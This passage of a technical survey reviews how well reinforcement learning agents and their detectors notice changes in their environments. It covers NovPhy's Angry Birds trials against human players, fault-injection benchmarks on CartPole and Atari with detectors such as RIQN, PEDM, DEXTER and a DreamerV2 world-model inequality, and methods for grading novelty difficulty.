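For each combination, an agent played 40 trials, each with 1 to 40 normal tasks followed by 40 novel ones. If every number of normal tasks was equally likely, each agent played nearly 97,000 tasks in total.

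The experimenters told the six reinforcement learners and Naive Adapt when the novelty began, so NovPhy has no detection scores for them. Only the hand-written programs and the random agent had to detect it. Their detectors used only changes in the agent's recent pass rate, not the screenshots or object lists. Averaged over the eight novelties, Datalab and Eagle's Wing each correctly detected the novelty in about 45% of trials, Pig Shooter in 15%, and the random agent in 28%. Datalab's average detection delay was about 8 tasks, and the random agent's was about 15.

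The random agent's score is a baseline for judging the others, because its successes were mostly luck and so were many of its alarms. A trial had about 20 normal tasks on average and always 40 novel ones, so a chance alarm would often come after the novelty began and count as a correct detection. Gamage and colleagues also compared twelve detector settings and reported the one with the highest detection score for each agent. They didn't use separate trials to choose the settings, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high.

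A pass-rate detector also needs the agent to be good at the normal task. When the slingshot moved to the right-hand side, Datalab failed every novel task in the second half of the trials, but its detector correctly identified the novelty in only 27% of trials. Datalab had probably already been failing many normal tasks, so its pass rate would have dropped little or not at all.

#### Comparison with people

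The experimenters recruited 47 people aged 20 to 35, none of them experienced Angry Birds players. Each person played ten trials, and each trial had one to four normal tasks followed by four novel ones. After every task, they reported whether they had noticed a novelty. They correctly detected the novelty in 96% of trials, with an average delay of 1.07 tasks, where 1 means they noticed it in the first novel task.

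The table compares people with the best of the four detection agents and one of the best learners. "Passed" means the share of the last two novel tasks that people completed, or of the last 20 for agents.

| Type | Novelty | People: detected | Datalab: detected | People: passed | DQN Adapt: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A pig or block has a new colour | 100% | 65% | 95% | 79% |
| Agents | A fan blows objects to the right | 95% | 49% | 85% | 73% |
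| Actions | An upward air current gets stronger | 90% | 44% | 78% | 56% |
| Interactions | Round wooden objects become magnetic | 95% | 42% | 69% | 75% |
| Relations | The slingshot is on the other side | 100% | 27% | 97% | 0% |
| Environment | Gravity is inverted | 96% | 44% | 92% | 1% |
| Goals | The air current pushes down instead of up | 92% | 43% | 78% | 45% |
| Events | A storm starts after the first bird dies | 97% | 46% | 76% | 21% |

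People were slowest to notice the stronger air current, the magnetic wood and the reversed air current. These novelties aren't visible until something moves through the air current or comes near the wood. People's detection rate was lowest for the stronger air current in the single-force scenario, where they only had to adjust the shot slightly.

The gap between people and agents in detection doesn't show that current learning methods are bad at noticing novelty, because people looked at the screen while the agents' detectors only counted successes. A program that checked the object list for unfamiliar colours might have caught the first novelty immediately. People also knew to look for novelties, and after a few trials they could have guessed that one would appear within the next few tasks.

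The different trial lengths also helped people. Suppose a player or detector has a 2% chance of a false alarm on each normal task. If a trial is equally likely to have any number of normal tasks from 1 to 4, false alarms would spoil about 5% of trials. With a range of 1 to 40, they would spoil about 32%.

Comparing task performance gives stronger evidence. Across all eight novelties, people passed about 84% of their last two tasks. DQN Adapt and Relational Adapt each passed about 44% of their last 20, after much more practice with the novelty. These two agents beat people only on the magnetic wood novelty, and they did not reach the human level there within the first four novel tasks.

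Both agents failed almost completely with the moved slingshot and inverted gravity because they used a supplied trajectory planner, which calculates where to release the bird to hit a target under normal conditions. They could learn to choose a different target but could not correct the planner's calculations. An agent that learned to control the release point directly might do better, though it would also have more to learn.

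Averaged by scenario, DQN Adapt's pass rate on late tasks was 37% to 59% in four of the scenarios, but only 11% in the one with multiple forces. People passed 87% of the tasks in that scenario, so it was not unusually hard for them.

People who took longer to notice the novelty tended to pass fewer tasks with the reversed air current in two scenarios and with the magnetic wood in one. The exception was the stronger air current in the single-force scenario, where people did equally well whether or not they had noticed it.

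### What this means for testing a learner

SAIL-ON gave agents only a limited number of instances in which to adjust and did not require them to use reinforcement learning. Of the first three teams that Kejriwal and Thomas evaluated in Monopoly, two instead used methods such as planning and probabilistic reasoning. Combining planning with learning was also common in related work. Goel and colleagues describe HYDRA, which plans and updates a learned model when the game changes, and SPOTTER, which uses reinforcement learning when its planner can't find a solution.

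Monopoly offers so many possible actions that Kejriwal and Thomas trained GNOME's machine learning agent to make only some decisions, such as whether to buy a property, and gave it fixed rules for the rest. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that other learning agents for Monopoly choose only the general type of action. If a novelty affects a decision that fixed rules handle, the learned policy may have no opportunity to respond.

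Using a planner's detection score as a target for a learner requires care. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent has a labelled value for each rent and can report when one changes, but a neural network trained to win games has no equivalent list. A tester could give the learner a separate monitor that reads the same game data, but its score would measure the monitor's performance, not whether the learned policy contains any information about the change.

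The published trials are also too short to show much ordinary relearning. In NovPhy, the DQN that kept learning passed about 19% of its late tasks, compared with 15% for the version that had stopped learning. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that Monopoly learners would need retraining after even a simple change in rent. Improvement may take thousands of games, which is a reason to test detection by freezing the policy and scoring the alarms instead of waiting for the agent to improve.

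A change of opponents could affect an agent's win rate and be mistaken for a novelty. Kejriwal and Thomas found that one of their rule-based agents won less often when another copy of it was playing. The tester should therefore keep the same opponents before and after the onset. In *Multi agent game domain monopoly*, Bonjour, Haliem and colleagues (2023) set one learning agent against three opponents with fixed policies, which is a sensible arrangement for detection too.

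### Choosing an environment

The choice depends mainly on the kind of change the tester wants to study and how much training the learner needs.

| What the tester wants to change | Environment | Main cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, prices or probabilities | Monopoly | Games can be long, luck requires many trials, and learners usually control only some decisions |
| The behavior of physical objects, in several kinds of task | NovPhy | A full evaluation needs about 97,000 tasks per agent, and the learners have no published detection scores |
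| Objects and crafting recipes in a realistic-looking world | PolyCraft | Three-dimensional observations are expensive, and NovelCraft's published results cover only new objects |
| A physical quantity, by a precise amount | Three-dimensional CartPole | Training should be cheap, but the task is simple and a skilled policy can hide the evidence |
| Things an agent must move around to find | VizDoom | Learning from images takes a lot of training, and new novelties need programming |

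CartPole is probably the best first test of a reinforcement learner, because it is practical to train several policies and repeat every trial. NovPhy is a better second step than Monopoly if the detector works from images or object positions. The tester should add trials in which the usual solution still works after the novelty begins, so that the detector can't succeed just by detecting that the agent has started to fail.

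## Injecting faults into control tasks and Atari games

A tester can describe a change in gravity or a faulty sensor with a single number, which helped make CartPole a good first test. Several research groups have built suites on this principle. They take standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot run, and introduce a fault in a sensor or motor, or change the physics. The agents are ordinary reinforcement learners with a detector attached, so these suites provide much more evidence about novelty detection in such agents than SAIL-ON does.

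### Mild faults and severe faults

Two suites appeared in 2021, five months apart, and neither cites the other. They take opposite approaches to how badly a fault should affect the agent.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used seven tasks: CartPole, LunarLander, a two-part pendulum called Acrobot, and four simulated walking or hopping robots. They trained a good policy for each and recorded 10,000 normal episodes for fitting detectors. For each kind of fault they recorded another 1,000 episodes, with the fault starting at a random step and lasting until the episode ended.

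| Fault | What happens after the onset |
|---|---|
| Noise | Some sensors gain a random error that is independent at each step |
| Shutdown | Some sensors read zero |
| Miscalibration | Some sensors show their true reading times a constant, such as 3 in CartPole |
| Drift | Some sensors gain an error that grows over time |
| Wind, from the left or the right | In CartPole, 66% of the pushes against the wind do nothing |
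| Gravity | Gravity changes slightly, for example to between 9 and 11 in CartPole instead of 9.8 |
| Body | A part's length or mass changes, or an engine's power does |

Danesh and Fern kept these faults mild because a crash is trivial to detect, and they wanted to test for warnings before a disaster. They limited sensor faults to 20% of an agent's sensors, although CartPole has only four sensors, so a fault in one affects 25% of them. The CartPole policy's average reward fell from 500 to between 405 and 448, depending on the fault.

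Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used much larger changes. They multiplied and divided each of five physical parameters of CartPole by every whole number from 2 to 10, which gave 90 altered versions. They also made 40 versions of Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole, and 20 of the game Pong with noisy, blurred or pixelated images. They then ran the trained policy in the altered versions and tested detectors only where it failed. This excludes harmless changes and the mild faults for which an early warning would be most useful.

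The three detectors measure how uncertain the policy network is. One trains several copies of the network from different random starting weights and measures how much their estimates of an action's value differ. The other two, Monte Carlo Dropout and DropConnect, randomly switch off parts of a single network and measure how much its outputs vary.

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that the ensemble of copies works best, but the evidence is weak. The ensemble's top CartPole result, with a pole four times the normal length, was an AUROC of 0.993 in the best of five trials. Its mean on that version was 0.883, close to DropConnect's 0.880. No method's best trial on Pendulum exceeded 0.727. In Pong, stronger corruption sometimes made detection harder. The ensemble's best score fell from 0.910 to 0.841 as blur increased, and from 0.823 to 0.634 as the image became more pixelated.

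### Detecting faults by prediction error

Danesh and Fern's main detector is the recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN), which has a memory of earlier sensor readings and learns a probability distribution for the next one. Each model in an ensemble of five draws eight predictions, and the anomaly score is the average distance between these 40 predictions and the actual reading. The alarm uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) of the scores, with a small allowance subtracted at each step, so several slightly high scores can together trigger it.

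Sensor faults were easier to detect than changes in the dynamics. Averaged over RIQN and three simpler or modified predictors, AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for sensor faults, depending on the task, and between 0.77 and 0.83 for wind, gravity and body changes.

RIQN detected sensor drift better when it predicted 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one. When a sensor drifts slowly, a one-step prediction starts from a reading that has already drifted, so the next reading is never far from the prediction. But a detector that predicts 20 steps ahead has to wait 20 steps to check the prediction.

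The detectors raised alarms on 9% to 18% of normal steps, which makes their average delays of five to seven steps less impressive. In CartPole, where the false-alarm rate was 18%, the average delay was 6.5 steps for sensor faults and 6.8 for the others. A program that raised alarms at random on 18% of steps would take about 5.6 steps on average to raise one. Danesh and Fern write that false alarms need to fall by orders of magnitude.

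In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) altered CartPole and three robot tasks in five ways, each with a minor and a severe setting. Three of the changes affect the agent's actions by multiplying them by a constant, adding random noise or adding a fixed offset. The other two change the body's mass and apply an outside force.

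Their detector, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), predicts the next state from the current state and the action. RIQN uses only the readings, so it can't tell a failed push from a step on which the agent didn't push. According to Nasvytis and colleagues, PEDM beat RIQN on almost all of the new tests and tied with it on Danesh and Fern's.

### Noise that is correlated over time

Nasvytis and colleagues thought that these suites neglected disturbances that persist over time, such as dirt on a lens. They generated such noise with an autoregressive model, in which each value depends partly on earlier ones:

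Y_t = μ + φ₁Y_{t−1} + φ₂Y_{t−2} + … + φ_pY_{t−p} + ε_t

Here Y_t is the noise at step t, μ is a constant, and ε_t is a new random value. The φ coefficients set how strongly past noise carries over. If they are all zero, the noise is independent at each step. The "1-step" version is Y_t = φ₁Y_{t−1} + ε_t. With φ₁ at 0.95, the value in the paper's illustration, consecutive noise values have the same sign about 90% of the time.

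The simplest of their three tests shows why a detector that checks each step separately can miss this. The true state stays constant, so the agent observes only noise. Before the onset, four successive readings might be +0.8, −1.1, +0.3 and −0.6. Afterwards they might be +0.8, +0.9, +0.7 and +0.8, each of which is ordinary by itself.

A predictor trained on independent noise learns to always guess the average, zero, because past readings don't help predict the next one. Its prediction error is therefore the size of the current reading. If the noise is equally strong before and after the onset, these errors have the same distribution in both periods, and AUROC is 0.5. PEDM scored 0.51 with 1-step noise and 0.50 with 2-step noise.

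Anyone who repeats this test needs to keep the strength of the noise constant. With φ₁ at 0.95 and ε_t unchanged, the spread of Y_t would eventually grow to about 3.2 times its original size, and a detector could pass just by picking up that increase. Dividing ε_t by the same factor prevents this.

In the other two tests, the agent performs a real task, with the noise added to its observations in one and to the state itself in the other. Nasvytis and colleagues first trained the policy with independent noise at one of three strengths, which reduced its reward by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random step, they switched to correlated noise of the same strength. The detector therefore had to notice that the noise had become correlated.

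### DEXTER

Nasvytis and colleagues designed a detector, DEXTER, that examines the last ten steps together. For each dimension of the state, it calculates many statistics, such as the number of peaks, the median, and the correlation between each value and earlier ones. It passes these to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values until each case is separated from the rest. Unusual cases need fewer splits, so they get a higher anomaly score. DEXTER then averages the scores over all dimensions.

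The table compares AUROCs averaged from the individual results that Nasvytis and colleagues report. The last two rows use Haider and colleagues' tests on CartPole and Reacher, a simulated robot arm.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise, constant state | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the observations | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Correlated noise in the state | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Minor faults in actions or physics | 0.65 | 0.74 |
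| Severe faults in actions or physics | 0.93 | 0.65 |

PEDM's average for noisy observations obscures a large difference between two types of noise. In Reacher, it scored 0.81 to 0.87 when each error depended on the previous one, but only 0.50 or 0.51 when each depended on the one two steps back. In the second case, neighbouring errors are unrelated, so a model that predicts only one step ahead can't detect the dependence.

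DEXTER did worse on severe faults than on minor ones, which Nasvytis and colleagues attribute to the time it needs to fill its window. They also added a CUSUM alarm to both DEXTER and PEDM. With the alarm, PEDM took no more than three steps on average to detect each severe fault in CartPole. They suggest using both kinds of detector together.

Their criticism of earlier work is partly overstated. They write that previous detectors judge each score separately without using the history, but Danesh and Fern's alarm already used a CUSUM, which accumulates evidence across scores. The drift fault in that suite also depends on time.

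Keeping the noise equally strong throughout makes the test demanding but unusual. A smudge normally appears on a clean lens, so it changes the size of the errors as well as their pattern. PEDM's near-chance scores therefore show that it has trouble detecting a change in pattern alone, but they do not show that it would miss most smudges.

### Two statistics instead of hundreds

DEXTER calculates 794 statistics for each dimension, which is slow. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced these to two and kept the isolation forests. One statistic is the mean of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

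k = s · exp(−d/σ²)

In this formula, d is the sum of the nine squared differences, and s and σ are constants that set the scale. Similar readings give a small d and so a high k.

DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.86 with noisy observations and 0.79 with a noisy state, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 for DEXTER on the same tasks. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

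Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. A calculation for the constant-state test suggests an answer. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and φ₁ is 0.95. Independent errors mostly cancel over ten steps, so the standard deviation of their mean is about 0.32. Correlated errors tend to share a sign, which raises it to about 0.92. The average d also falls, from 18 to about 4. Both statistics change considerably even though no individual reading looks unusual.

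Aljaafari and colleagues claim that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with noisy observations, but their table shows PEDM ahead in one, by 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM was also clearly better on four of the five severe faults in Reacher, scoring 0.95 to 0.99 against DEEDEE's 0.65 to 0.72. DEEDEE also needs tuning, since the researchers chose σ using a separate set of 100 episodes. If those episodes contained anomalies, the detector had an advantage it would not have against an unforeseen fault.

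### Other ways to score a transition

In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025), Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues point out that an agent can face an out-of-distribution situation for two reasons. It may have reached a state that was rare in training, such as an unvisited corner in the key world, or the environment's transition function may have changed, as with the blue key. They argue that detectors designed to find changed transitions cannot identify unfamiliar states as the cause.

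Their detector learns normal transitions with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data. Unfamiliar transitions should be harder to reconstruct. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks the scores of normal cases that the detector did not train on. With 999 such scores and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold would be the 990th lowest score.

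In its standard form, conformal prediction guarantees this false-positive rate only if new normal cases are interchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold. Successive steps in an episode are not interchangeable, because each depends on the one before. The guarantee covers only false positives, so the detector may still miss a particular novelty.

The most recent comparison supports combining evidence from several steps. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) used OOD-RL-Bench to test 15 detectors in six environments. The paper's new detector, which compares how likely a transition is forwards and backwards, beat PEDM on AUROC. Including the backward direction added no measurable benefit, so the paper recommends a simpler version that uses only the forward model.

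Averaging the score over 20 steps raised AUROC by 0.040 at the middle level of fault severity, while including the action added only 0.010 across all levels. The new detector took 1.7 microseconds to score a transition, compared with 222 for PEDM.

### Ready-made variants of games and robots

Testers can use existing tools for some faults instead of programming them all. HackAtari (2024) supplies altered versions of Atari games, and the Real-World RL Suite (2020) does the same for DeepMind Control, a collection of simulated robotics and other physical tasks. Zollicoffer and colleagues used both, along with NovGrid for MiniGrid.

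| Task | Novelties |
|---|---|
| Freeway | The cars become invisible, turn black, or freeze |
| Kangaroo | The player suddenly changes floors, the difficulty jumps to its maximum, or the monkeys vanish |
| Seaquest | The enemies vanish, gravity gets stronger, or the oxygen never runs out |
| Boxing | One of the agent's arms stops working, the boxers swap places on screen, or both look identical |
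| Four DeepMind Control tasks | A body part gets larger or heavier, the images become noisy, or friction or joint damping increases |
| MiniGrid's door-and-key task | The door jams or disappears, lava surrounds the goal, movements are reversed, or the agent teleports |

The onset of the change varies between these tests. In Freeway the change happens at step 100, and in some other cases the onset is the moment when the agent could first observe the change. The body and friction changes in DeepMind Control start at step 1, so those episodes have no normal period. Zollicoffer and colleagues measured false positives in separate episodes of the unaltered tasks.

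### Comparing predictions with a world model

Zollicoffer and colleagues wanted a detector without a tuned threshold, because choosing a threshold requires some idea of how large the novelty will be. They used DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. At each step, DreamerV2 combines a summary of the past, h, with the current image, x, to produce a probability distribution over z, a compressed description of the current situation.

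The detector compares this full estimate with three estimates that use less information. One uses only the history, another only the image, and the third uses neither. It measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and otherwise positive. The current step counts as normal if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

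where h₀ stands for an empty history. The left side measures how much the image changed the prediction from history. The right side measures how much better the image-only estimate is than the estimate that uses neither. It acts as the threshold, and it changes from step to step.

Suppose the agent toggles a door with the correct key. The estimate that uses neither the image nor the history has a divergence of 10 from the full estimate, and the image-only estimate has a divergence of 3, so the threshold is 10 − 3 = 7. If the door opens as usual, the history-only estimate is nearly right, and its divergence might be 1, which raises no alarm. If the door jams, the history-only estimate is wrong because the model predicted an open door, and a divergence of 9 would raise an alarm.

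An image can also be so unfamiliar that using it alone gives a worse estimate than using nothing. The right side of the inequality then becomes negative. Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the inequality fails and the detector raises an alarm.

This is a useful rule of thumb, but a violation doesn't prove that something has changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical properties of KL divergence could cause a violation without any novelty. The rule also has no setting for accepting more false positives in return for a shorter delay.

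#### The tests

Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent in each normal environment, froze it, and recorded 300 episodes for each novelty, although their appendix gives the amount as 50,000 steps. They compared the inequality with RIQN, which they trained on a million normal transitions and tuned for each environment. They also tested PP-MARE, a simpler method in which the world model reconstructs two images, one from its prediction and one after it receives the real observation. PP-MARE raises an alarm when the average pixel difference between the two images exceeds a tuned threshold.

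| Measure | MiniGrid | Atari | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, inequality | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 | At most 0.01 |
| False positive rate, RIQN | 0.52 | 0.31 on average | 0.28 on average |
| Novelties for which the world model had a higher AUROC than RIQN | 4 of 5 | 10 of 12, with two ties | 17 of 24 |

The difference in false positives is the strongest result. If these rates are per step, though, even a rate of 0.01 could mean five false alarms in a 500-step episode.

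In Atari, the inequality had a shorter average detection delay than RIQN for all 12 novelties. When the boxers swapped places, it raised an alarm almost immediately, while RIQN took 509 steps. It took 53 steps to detect the disabled arm in Boxing and 46 to detect the stronger gravity in Seaquest, while PP-MARE took about half as long for both.

In DeepMind Control, each method had the shorter detection delay on 12 of the 24 novelties. Some of RIQN's apparent speed came from its frequent alarms. In CartPole, where it was faster on five of six novelties, its false positive rate was 0.68. But RIQN had a higher AUROC for the weaker image noise in all four tasks. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so RIQN's scores were better at detecting slight noise regardless of how often it raised alarms.

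All three detectors failed on some of the same changes. For example, none scored above 0.52 when extra damping stiffened the joints of a four-legged robot. The detectors worked from images, and a change in the joints may have little visible effect.

The AUROC figures use only the left side of the inequality as the anomaly score. They show that the world model's predictions contain useful information but, unlike the false positive rates and delays, they do not test the automatic threshold.

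The comparison also favours the world model in two ways. Danesh and Fern built RIQN for short lists of at most 28 sensor readings per step, and Zollicoffer and colleagues note that it becomes much slower with larger observations. Zollicoffer and colleagues also left out PEDM, even though Haider and colleagues had already found it better than RIQN at detecting changed dynamics. The results are good evidence for using a world model with image observations, but they don't show that it would beat the best detectors on ordinary sensor data.

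The inequality also depends on the type of world model. A version for a transformer-based world model kept the low false positive rate in Freeway, but its AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.88, compared with at least 0.985 for DreamerV2. The inequality can't be used with a diffusion model that generates images directly, so Zollicoffer and colleagues used PP-MARE instead and got scores of about 0.98.

#### When the detector flags the wrong thing

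Another experiment shows how the agent's training can cause false alarms. In MiniGrid's door-and-key task, the agent always started on the left and walked through the door to a goal on the right. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal and counted an alarm as correct only if it came when the agent interacted with the goal. The detector's accuracy was 0.49. It usually raised its first alarm earlier, when the agent moved from left to right and saw the far side of the open door.

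The far side of the door was part of the normal world, but the agent had rarely needed to look at it during training. When the researchers trained another agent from both sides of the door, accuracy rose to 0.91. They could choose this fix because they already knew which view was causing the alarms. A tester without that knowledge could vary the agent's starting position throughout training and check for false positives in normal episodes that begin in unusual places.

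## Grading novelties by difficulty

Control suites often label faults as minor or severe. A severe fault usually hurts the agent's performance more but tends to be easier to detect, so it could count as either a harder or an easier novelty. Testers therefore need to distinguish how hard a novelty is to detect, how hard it is to adapt to, and how much it harms an agent that keeps its old policy.

The table below gives the likely answers for four changes to the key world, assuming the detector receives the type and colour of every object.

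| Change | Noticing it | Adapting to it | Harm to the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walls turn purple | Easy, at first sight | The agent has nothing to learn | None, if the policy ignores wall colour |
| The blue key replaces the yellow one | Harder, because the first evidence is a failed toggle | The agent must learn to fetch the other key | Nearly total |
| Lava becomes harmless | Very hard for an agent that avoids lava | The agent must explore to find the shortcut | None |
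| A wall replaces the door | Easy, at first sight | Impossible | Total |

The purple walls are easy to notice and probably harmless, while the key change is harder to notice and makes the old policy fail. But a trained network can perform badly on inputs it has never received, so a tester should measure the effect on performance even when a change looks cosmetic.

### Expert labels and the Monopoly results

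The simplest way to grade novelties is to ask people who know the domain. SAIL-ON's teams labelled novelties easy, medium or hard, but accounts differ on what the labels meant. Doctor, Task and colleagues (2023) write in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* that the labels refer to both detection and adaptation. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023) mention only adaptation in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, although the two papers share four authors. Gamage and colleagues note that evaluators generally put more weight on adaptation, because an agent in a changing world has to perform its task.

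Gopalakrishnan and colleagues published results that allow a rough test of the labels. In each trial, their planning agent played 100 games of Monopoly against three baseline players with hand-written strategies, and one novelty began partway through. The evaluators sorted the novelties into three classes:

- **Class novelties (CN)** add new kinds of object or action, such as a new kind of property.
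- **Attribute novelties (AN)** change values, such as rents or mortgage rates.
- **Representation novelties (RN)** rearrange things, such as the order of properties on the board or the colour sets they belong to.

The paper's "novelty detection accuracy" (NDA) is the percentage of correctly detected trials, so a trial with an early false alarm counts as a failure. The first row below shows the paper's "pre-novelty win percentage" (PNWP).

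| Novelty | Detected: this agent | Detected: best competitor | Games won: this agent | Games won: best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PNWP) | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| CN, medium | 46.67% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| CN, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN, easy | 90.32% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| AN, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
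| RN, easy | 52% | 3.33% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| RN, medium | 32% | 13.33% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| RN, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent's win rate fell sharply from easy to hard class novelties, while its detection rate rose slightly. Four equally good players would each win 25% of games, so the hard class novelties removed nearly all of the agent's advantage.

For representation novelties, the win rate rose with difficulty instead of falling, from 75.0% on easy ones to 81.6% on hard ones. The agent even won more often with hard novelties than with none. One possible reason is that the three opponents were playing the changed game too, and a novelty that hurts them more than it hurts the agent raises the agent's win rate. The evaluators kept the novelties secret, so the published results can't confirm this.

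The last two columns of the table give six sequences of win rates from easy to hard, one for each class in each column. Only the sequence for the agent's own results on class novelties falls steadily, as all six should if the labels are right. Random labels would also produce one such sequence out of six on average. The labels were somewhat more accurate at the extremes, since the hard novelties had lower win rates than the easy ones in four of the six sequences.

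The paper doesn't give the number of trials, but the percentages suggest roughly 25 to 31 per row for this agent, since 48% could be 12 out of 25 and 90.32% could be 28 out of 31. With so few trials, the difference between two detection rates near 45% would typically vary by about 13 percentage points by chance. The rise from 40% to 48% is therefore very little evidence of a real change, and even the fall from 52% to 32% could be due to chance.

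The competitors' fall from 90% to 20% on attribute novelties is much too large to explain this way. Every competitor did badly on the hard ones, yet Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent still detected 75% of them. A difficulty label that fit the other teams' agents would have been misleading for this one.

The win rates are based on many more games. If the novelty began halfway through on average, 25 trials would include about 1,250 games after it. The rise on representation novelties may therefore be real for the particular novelties tested, but it might depend on only a few of them. The competitors' columns also need caution, because the best competitor may be a different team in each row. The paper gives the same competitor win rate, 58.448%, for the easy class and easy representation novelties, which could be a copying error.

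These results show that a harder label doesn't reliably mean a lower detection rate or win rate. They can't show that the labels are useless in general, and they don't separate how much a novelty harms an agent from how hard it is to adapt to. To separate the two, the evaluators would have needed to run the same agent with its updating switched off. If it won 76% of games before a novelty, 30% afterwards without updating, and 60% with updating, the novelty would have lowered its win rate by 46 points and adaptation would have recovered 30 of them.

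### Adjusting the severity

When a number controls the size of a fault, a tester can raise it in steps to find the level at which a detector starts to detect the fault. Mittag and colleagues did this for a LunarLander fault that exaggerates the craft's movement. At severity σ, the simulator multiplies each change in the craft's state by 1 + 1.5σ. They scored PEDM, a prediction-error detector, on 20 episodes at each level.

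| Severity | Movement multiplied by | AUROC | Normal scores above a threshold that catches 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

This grading is much clearer than the Monopoly labels because only one thing changes between rows. It also shows that a single score for a fault can mislead. PEDM's scores on exaggerated movement were not much better than chance at severity 0.1, but a tester who tried only severity 0.8 might conclude that it handles the fault well.

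The sweep grades only detection and doesn't report the lander's reward at each level, so it can't show whether the faults that PEDM missed were harmless. A high AUROC also doesn't mean a prompt alarm. At severity 0.8, PEDM took an average of 297 of the 334 steps after the onset to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold very cautiously.

Severity values are not comparable between faults, so two faults set to 0.5 may not be equally serious. At that value, the sensor-noise fault adds errors half as large as each reading's normal spread, the dropout fault has a 40% chance of setting each reading to zero, and the delay fault shows the state from five steps earlier. The scale also doesn't measure how suddenly a fault begins. Gradual drift takes 200 steps to reach full strength, so its first few steps look almost normal at any severity.

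More severe novelties can be harder to detect. In Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's tests on Pong, stronger blur lowered the best detector's score. A severity sweep should therefore include several levels, because testing only the two endpoints could miss a rise and fall in the score between them.

### Ranking novelties by the best detector

A tester can also grade novelties after the experiment, by how well the best available detector did on each. Mittag and colleagues' nine faults fall into three rough groups:

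| Best detector's AUROC | Faults |
|---|---|
| 0.997 to 0.999 | Sensor noise, sensor dropout, shuffled readings, and a sudden shift in all readings |
| 0.869 to 0.927 | Exaggerated movement, a stuck engine control, and gradual drift |
| 0.636 to 0.697 | Delayed readings, and exaggerated movement only when the main engine fires |

This method needs no theory of difficulty and gives a useful target for new detectors. If the best of eight detectors scores 0.636, a ninth that scores 0.8 is probably using evidence that the others don't. But the ranking depends on which detectors were tested, so one new detector could move a fault from the hardest group to the easiest.

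The ranking also depends on the severity settings. At severity 0.1, PEDM scored 0.608 on exaggerated movement, which is lower than any of the nine best scores. Another detector might have done better at that level, but the middle group's position clearly depends partly on the size of its faults. The policy affects the ranking as well, because a lander that fired its main engine more often would produce more evidence of the fault that depends on that engine.

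### Measuring the complexity of a domain

The grading methods so far need either an expert or an experiment. Doctor, Task and colleagues hoped a more general measure of a domain's complexity would help predict difficulty in advance. They distinguish complexity, which describes the whole space of possibilities, from difficulty, the challenge a particular novelty poses within that space.

Complexity can be divided into intrinsic and extrinsic parts. Intrinsic complexity doesn't depend on the agent and covers the environment and the possible ways of completing the task. Extrinsic complexity depends on the agent and covers its performance, goals, possible plans and skills. For example, adding a boulder to a maze makes the environment more complex but can make the task simpler by blocking wrong turns.

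Complexity can affect detection. Both papers describe an underwater robot whose software worked in a simulator, where any change in its sensor readings meant that something important had changed. In the sea, many different readings could correspond to the same situation, so the software tended to keep reporting discrepancies and replanning until its developers grouped similar readings together. In a novelty test, these reports of normal variation would count as false positives.

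The later paper proposes three kinds of measurement:

- **Dimensionality** is the size of the problem. One version counts the possible states, and another counts the possible sequences of moves as b^d, where b is the number of options at each turn and d is the length of an average game. Both use the base-10 logarithm of the count.
- **Sparsity** describes how rare successful strategies are.
- **Diversity** describes how varied the relevant information is. The paper's main measure for it is entropy.

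Doctor and colleagues estimated the state-space complexity of several domains, including four from SAIL-ON. Ordinary CartPole has a complexity of 6, meaning it has about 10⁶ states. The figure is 24 for the three-dimensional version, about 60 for a pogo stick task in PolyCraft, and up to about 80 for Monopoly. Some of these numbers depend on arbitrary choices. For CartPole, the researchers divided the cart's position and the pole's angle into 100 values each. Using 1,000 values each would raise the complexity from 6 to 8 without changing the game.

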